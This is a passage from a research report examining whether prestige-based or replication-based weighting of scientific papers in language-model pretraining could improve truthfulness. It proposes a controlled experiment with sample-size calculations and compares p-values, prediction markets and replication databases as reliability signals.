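Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025), in *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, trained classifiers to sort health texts into scientific, popular, alternative-medicine and disinformation categories. They took the scientific examples either from the most cited 10% of articles or from articles chosen regardless of citations. When the classifiers read only the start of each text, the best scores out of 1 were 0.980 with the highly cited articles and 0.982 with those chosen regardless of citations. The difference was not significant for these or for longer excerpts.

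This result suggests that ordinary papers are as useful as famous ones for training a classifier to recognise scientific writing. The classifier did not measure whether claims were true. In one of the simpler classifiers, "et al" and "participants" were among the strongest signs of scientific text, and a fabricated paper can contain both.

*SCIENCEMETER* (2025) trained models on new papers from ten fields, without selecting the papers by citations, and measured how much earlier knowledge the models kept. Models kept less in fields where papers had more citations on average (correlation −0.71). In political science, with 1.8 citations per paper, a model kept over 90% of what it had known, compared with 72% in materials science, with 7.2 citations per paper.

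The developers suggest that highly cited fields change faster, so new findings conflict with old ones more often. But comparing fields can't show whether the highly cited papers within a field are better or worse to train on. The test also counted a claim as correct if the paper supported it, so a model could score well by repeating a false finding.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) compared the answers of an existing model, GPT-5, with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on medical questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59% for the least cited reviews to 79% for the most cited. The model may have learned more about prominent findings, but highly cited reviews may also address easier questions. For example, GPT-5 did much better when the correct answer was "yes" than when the review had found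 too little evidence.

Work from 2026 has not tested whether weighting pretraining data by prestige makes models more truthful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses 720,341 pairs of papers to train a model to prefer the more cited paper in each pair, but it aims to teach scientific taste rather than truthfulness. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes training on 1.8 million arXiv papers that language models had screened for quality without using journal rank.

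### The missing experiment

A direct test would train otherwise identical models on four versions of the same collection of full papers:

1. **Uniform:** every paper has the same weight.
2. **Prestige:** papers from the top tenth of journals in each field have a weight of 4.
3. **Random:** a random tenth of the text, drawn from all journals, has a weight of 4.
4. **Bottom removed:** the lowest-ranked tenth is left out, and the other papers fill the space.

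The most important comparison is between the prestige and random versions. The random set should match the top-tier papers in field, year and length, so that the two versions differ only in which journals' papers they repeat. If both beat the uniform version by the same amount, the gain came from repetition rather than prestige.

The uniform version is a close enough comparison for removing the bottom tenth, so a separate random version is unnecessary. Dropping a random tenth would leave the mix of journals unchanged and raise the number of passes over the remaining papers from 1 to only about 1.11.

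The researchers should start with a model that has not yet trained on scientific papers, because otherwise every version would already have learned many of the findings at equal weights. They could then train it on papers alone, which would raise the top tier's share of the training text from 1.5% in the report's earlier example to 31%. If prestige weighting had no effect under these conditions, it would probably have none in an ordinary training mix.

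Each training run by Touchent and colleagues took about 8,700 GPU-hours (one specialised processor running for an hour is one GPU-hour). Running each version three times at that scale would take about 104,000 GPU-hours in total.

#### Claims with known replication outcomes

The first test would be to ask each model whether specific findings are true and compare its answers with replication results. Tyner and colleagues' 274 claims are a good start, but they all come from well-known journals. The test also needs claims from ordinary journals, to show whether prestige weighting makes the model worse at judging them.

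Overall accuracy could hide a harmful change. Suppose half of the findings replicated, and a model labels as true 60% of those that replicated and 60% of those that didn't. If prestige weighting raises both rates to 70%, the model's accuracy stays at 50%, but it now labels more of the failed findings as true. The researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the two groups. They should also allow "don't know" as an answer and count it separately from wrong answers.

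Findings whose replications are in the training text need a separate score, because they are the only ones for which the weighting can change the balance between the original study and the replication.

#### Effect sizes

In the second test, the model would estimate the size of each effect, and the error would be the difference between its estimate and the result of the replication or a later meta-analysis. If the model gives a correlation of 0.25 and the replication found 0.10, the error is 0.15. The difference is a better measure than the ratio, which becomes very large when the true effect is close to zero.

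The questions should include studies that found no effect, since models tend to predict one. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on recent biomedical studies, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict results from the research question alone. The model predicted a significant effect for 63 of the 104 papers that had found none.

#### General facts

The third test would check whether the weighting makes the model worse at ordinary factual questions. For medicine, the researchers could use the questions that Wang and Chen generated from 8,533 Cochrane reviews. In a manual check of 100 questions, 86 were fully consistent with the review, so the answer key needs some corrections.

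Cochrane reviews appear in a highly cited journal, so prestige weighting would give the model extra copies of the answers. The researchers should leave the reviews out of training or give them the same weight in every version of the training data.

### How many questions it would take

With 274 claims and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one model's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{274}} \approx 0.030$$

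or 3 points. The effective error is probably larger, because the claims come from only 164 papers and claims from the same paper are likely to stand or fall together.

If prestige weighting has any benefit, it is likely to be small, since even a favourable estimate of journal reliability would improve the training data by only about two points. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each model answered a separate set of questions, the number needed for each would be

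$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.52 \times 0.48)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces this number. Some questions are easier than others, and with separate sets one model might get more of the easy ones by chance. With a shared set, questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If D is the share of such questions and d is the difference in accuracy, then

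$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (D - d^2)}{d^2}$$

| Share of questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed to detect a 2-point difference |
|---|---|
| 50% (as if the answers were unrelated) | 9,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 5% | 970 |

In the 10% case, one model would be right and the other wrong on about 195 of the 1,950 questions. The better model would get about 117 of these right and the other 78, a difference of 39 questions, or 2% of the total. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about four times as many questions.

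Even with this method, Tyner and colleagues' 274 claims are too few. If the models' results differed on 10% of questions, a test using these claims could reliably detect only a difference of about 5 points or more. Adding the 190 replications that Dougherty and Horne analysed and the 663 disease associations that Dumas-Mallet and colleagues compared with meta-analyses would bring the total to about 1,100, if none overlap, which is enough to detect a difference of about 2.6 points. With the 8,533 Cochrane questions, a test could detect a difference of about 1 point, but those questions test medical knowledge more broadly.

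Testing the models on more questions can't correct for differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same data in a different order will differ in accuracy. If accuracy typically varies by half a point between runs, comparing one run of each version adds a standard error of 0.7 points. Three runs of each would reduce it to 0.4. The researchers could estimate the variation between runs by comparing the three uniform runs.

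Researchers should also choose the journal score, the weight and the main comparison before seeing any results. Otherwise they could try several versions of prestige weighting and report only the one that happened to work, a practice that leads to many unreliable findings in journals.

If the prestige and random versions had the same overall score on 1,100 claims, but one was right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the margin of error for the difference in scores would be about 1.9 points, before allowing for differences between runs. The experiment could rule out a benefit of 3 points, but not 1 point.

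## Other signals of reliability that could set the weights

A developer could weight a paper by the strength of its evidence, by experts' forecasts of whether it would replicate, or by existing replications, rather than by the rank of the journal it appeared in. To be useful, a signal has to predict replication, be available for a large share of papers and be hard to fake.

### P-values

The p-value of a paper's main finding predicts replication much better than the paper's journal does, at least in the social sciences. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 replications from four large projects. Findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and findings with weaker p-values replicated 28% of the time, which are the rates Bogdan cites. This split accounted for 20% of the variation in outcomes. Impact factor accounted for about 2%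 in Dougherty and Horne's 190 replications, although the two analyses used different statistical models.

Weighting by p-value could therefore change the training data more than weighting by journal. About 47% of the 103 findings must have been in the stronger group, given that 49% replicated overall. With a weight of 4, the stronger group's share of the text would rise to 78%, and the share of replicable findings would rise by

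$$(0.78 - 0.47) \times 46 \approx 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

A 10-point gap in favour of prestigious journals would add only about 2 points in the earlier example. The difference is partly because the stronger group is much larger than the top tenth of journals.

P-values are also a signal of reliability for preprints, which have no journal score. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, report 29 high-powered replications. Of the 19 claims with a reported p-value below 0.001, 14 replicated, compared with three of the eight with a larger or less precisely reported p-value. The numbers are small, but the pattern matches the one in journals.

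Findings with lower p-values are not always more reliable. Among the first reports of disease associations that Dumas-Mallet and colleagues examined, those with p-values below 0.005 held up no better than the rest. A p-value measures how easily chance could produce a result, so a low one does not rule out a badly chosen comparison group or an analysis that researchers picked because it gave a significant result.

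Many papers also lack a usable p-value. Bogdan's program found p-values in 72% of 372,633 empirical psychology articles. Papers that prove theorems or report interview studies have none. Some authors write only "p < .05", which could mean 0.049 or 0.0001. A program such as statcheck can recalculate the exact value from the full test result, but Bogdan could extract full test results for only 36% of the p-values.

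The program must then work out which p-value belongs to the main finding. Bogdan avoided this by using an article's overall share of fragile results, which predicted the outcomes of 113 replication attempts with 63.7% accuracy. A p-value cut-off of 0.005 for the main finding would have classified about 73% of Gordon and colleagues' findings correctly. The overall share may be less informative because it includes results from minor tests, but the two samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

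P-values are very easy to fake. A paper mill can simply type "p < .001", and a researcher who knows that small p-values get extra weight has a reason to run more analyses in search of one. Software such as statcheck can catch inconsistent numbers, but not consistent numbers from invented data. A developer would need to screen for fabrication before using p-values.

### Sample size and preregistration

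Sample size adds information that the p-value leaves out. Suppose two studies each compare a treated group with an untreated one, and both report p = 0.004. The estimated effect is about 0.58 standard deviations if a study has 50 people per group and about 0.20 if it has 400. The smaller study is more likely to have exaggerated the effect, for the reasons given earlier in the report.

Raw sample size predicts replication less reliably, partly because studies count different things. The two largest samples among the COVID-19 claims were 63,036 and 14,932 ratings, and neither claim replicated. One person can supply many ratings, so such a study may have far fewer independent observations than its sample size suggests. A developer would have to compare sample sizes only among studies with similar designs, or use the width of the confidence interval instead.

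Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data. It should reduce selective analysis, the kind of bias that sharply lowered the share of true findings in the earlier calculations. But researchers preregistered only about 2% of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017, so a bonus for preregistration would mostly favour recent papers over older ones. Researchers can also register a vague plan or quietly depart from a precise one, and a program that only checked for a link to a registration would give these papers the bonus too.

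### Forecasts by people

In a prediction market on replications, people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the final price serves as a forecast. The markets that Gordon and colleagues analysed were right 73% of the time, while surveys of the same people were right 66%. Of the 31 findings that the markets expected to fail, 28 did, but only about two-thirds of those they expected to replicate did. A developer could therefore rely on such forecasts more for lowering weights than for raising them. Some of the findings that failed to replicate may still be true, however, because two of the four projects had limited power to detect effects smaller than the published ones.

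SCORE, the DARPA programme that included Tyner and colleagues' replications, collected replicability forecasts for 3,000 papers from two teams. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73%, with a range of 68 to 76% depending on how the forecast was calculated. For repliCATS, the median was 68% and the range was 59 to 78%.

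The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78%, which are the top ends of those ranges. Choosing the best method after seeing the outcomes makes accuracy look higher than it would be on new claims. With only 37 replications, even the median of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Human forecasters have not clearly beaten the simple p-value rule, and they may be relying on p-values themselves. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes 22 tests of hypotheses in new settings that had no original p-value. According to Marcoci and colleagues, forecasters were right on half of them. In the COVID-19 project, experienced forecasters classified 61% of claims correctly and beginners 69%. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, someone who predicted that every claim would replicate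 would have been right on 66% of them.

Human forecasts would be too expensive to collect for a whole corpus. At 10,000 tokens per paper, the 50 billion scientific tokens in this report's worked example would be about 5 million papers, and SCORE's 3,000 papers are 0.06% of that. A prediction market also needs replications to settle its contracts. If its prices set training weights, authors and publishers would have a reason to bet on their own papers.

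### Forecasts by machines

Software could score millions of papers, but its record is mixed. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three AI systems that SCORE teams had built to predict experts' judgments. The systems matched the overall spread of those judgments modestly well, but they could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

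*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) used 402 past replications to train programs that trade on whether scientific claims will replicate. The programs used 41 features of each claim, including statistical results, author characteristics and measures of the journal. They predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate, and 17 did. Their average forecast was nearly the same for the claims that replicated (67%) as for those that failed (66%). When researchers traded alongside the programs, the combined markets got 16 of the 30 right.

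Later systems have done better. The Center for Open Science ran a three-round public competition that used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% for every claim would score 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

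In the third round, which used 41 claims about health behaviour from a different replication project, only eight of 15 teams scored below 0.25. Still, 61% of the claims in the fifth that teams rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 29% in the fifth rated least likely. That gap is larger than any advantage for prestigious journals in the evidence so far, but it compares the extremes and uses each team's best model, chosen after the results were known. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it treats automated forecasts as a practical solution.

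| Signal | Correct predictions | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| P-value of the main finding, cut-off at 0.005 | 73% | 103 |
| Share of fragile results | 64% | 113 |
| Prediction markets, four earlier projects | 73% | 103 |
| Replication Markets, SCORE | 73% | 37 |
| repliCATS, SCORE | 68% | 37 |
| Trading programs with 41 features | 57% | 30 |
| Median team, second round of the competition | 63% | 130 |

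The samples differ in difficulty, so small differences in the table mean little.

Authors could also game machine scores. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) found that one text-based model's predictions correlated with language style, which does not cause a finding to replicate. If such a score set the training weights, an author could raise a paper's score by having a language model rewrite the text.

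*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compared SCORE's human and machine forecasts with actual replicability and found a median correlation of 0.23 (range −0.10 to 0.47), which accounts for about 5% of the variation. For other possible signs of credibility, the median correlation was 0.08, but the range was 0.01 to 0.55, so at least one sign was moderately related to one kind of repeatability. The Center for Open Science gives disciplinary norms and journal policies as examples of these signs. A policy such as requiring authors to share data does not measure a journal's rank, so the 0.08 should not be read as a result about journal prestige.

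### Replication records and systematic reviews

A developer can look up some replication results instead of predicting them. FORRT, a research-training network, maintains FLoRA, a library that links original studies to later attempts to repeat them. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler report in *Did you know this study was replicated?* that it holds over 2,100 pairs and that a program can search it by DOI, a paper's permanent identifier. Two people check each entry.

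The main weakness of replication results as a signal is their coverage. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026) write in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* that the replicability of over 95% of psychological research is unknown. Researchers also don't choose studies to replicate at random, so a developer shouldn't assume that a paper nobody has tried to replicate is average, good or bad.

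Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) found in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Of the 274 claims that Tyner and colleagues tested, 259 had a single replication. Combining the two studies can still improve the estimate of the effect if the calculation accounts for the original having been selected because its result was significant. When van Aert and colleagues did this, the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals.

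A replication is harder to fake than a p-value because someone has to publish another study. But FLoRA labels a replication a success or failure based on how the replicators describe their own results, so a team friendly or hostile to the original study could influence the label.

Where several studies of a question exist, a systematic review, which gathers them by a set procedure, is a better basis for weights. A developer could give the review extra weight instead of trying to pick the best papers it covers. Reviews inherit some faults from the literature, including fabricated studies and missing negative results, and most new findings have no review.

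### Weighting claims instead of papers

Even a perfect score for a paper would be a crude training weight, because one paper makes many claims. Tyner and colleagues counted 3,066 claims in 200 papers, or about 15 per paper. If a replication shows that one of a paper's 15 claims is wrong, cutting the paper's weight to a quarter would also reduce the model's exposure to the other 14 by three-quarters. Raising the weight to 4 would repeat the false claim along with the sound ones.

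A finer method would weight individual sentences. A developer could multiply the training error on the sentences that state the failed claim by 0.25 and leave the rest of the paper at 1. If those sentences contain 200 of the paper's 10,000 tokens, the change affects 2% of the text. But the model would learn less about what the original study reported, and the lower weight wouldn't teach it why the claim is doubtful.

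The developer could keep both facts by looking up the paper's DOI and adding a short note about the replication to every copy, such as "A later study with 2,000 participants found a correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.25 here." Unlike a source label, this note concerns a particular finding. It should give the numbers rather than call the claim refuted, since FORRT warns that one failed replication does not show that the original finding was false.

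Notes would also make upweighting less dangerous. In the earlier example with one original paper and one failed replication, giving the original a weight of 4 made the model 80% confident in its finding. Suppose each copy of the original came with a note that stated the failed result as often as the paper stated its finding. The training data would then contain four supporting statements for every five opposing ones, and the model's confidence would be 44%. A real note would be shorter and have a smaller effect.

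Whether the note comes before or after the paper could matter, and a developer could test both. If the note comes first, the model learns to predict the original claim given the failed replication. Putting it after the paper teaches the model to predict the failure given the claim, which is closer to what a user needs from an answer.

A retraction notice could work in the same way, but it should include the reason, because fabricated data cast doubt on every result in a paper and plagiarism does not. For fabricated papers, it would be safer to leave out the text and keep only the notice. Neither kind of note would appear on other papers that repeat the claim unless the developer also searched those papers' reference lists for the original's DOI.

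The studies described here tested how well p-values, forecasts and replication records predict replication, but did not use them to weight a language model's training data. The pretraining experiments earlier in the report selected or weighted text by other features, such as journal rank, topic and educational value. Researchers could add a version weighted by p-value to the experiment proposed in the previous section. If the 14-point improvement in the training text held up, its effect on a model would be easier to detect than the effect of a 2-point improvement from journal rank. Researchers would have to choose the p-value cut-off without using the claims later used to test the models.
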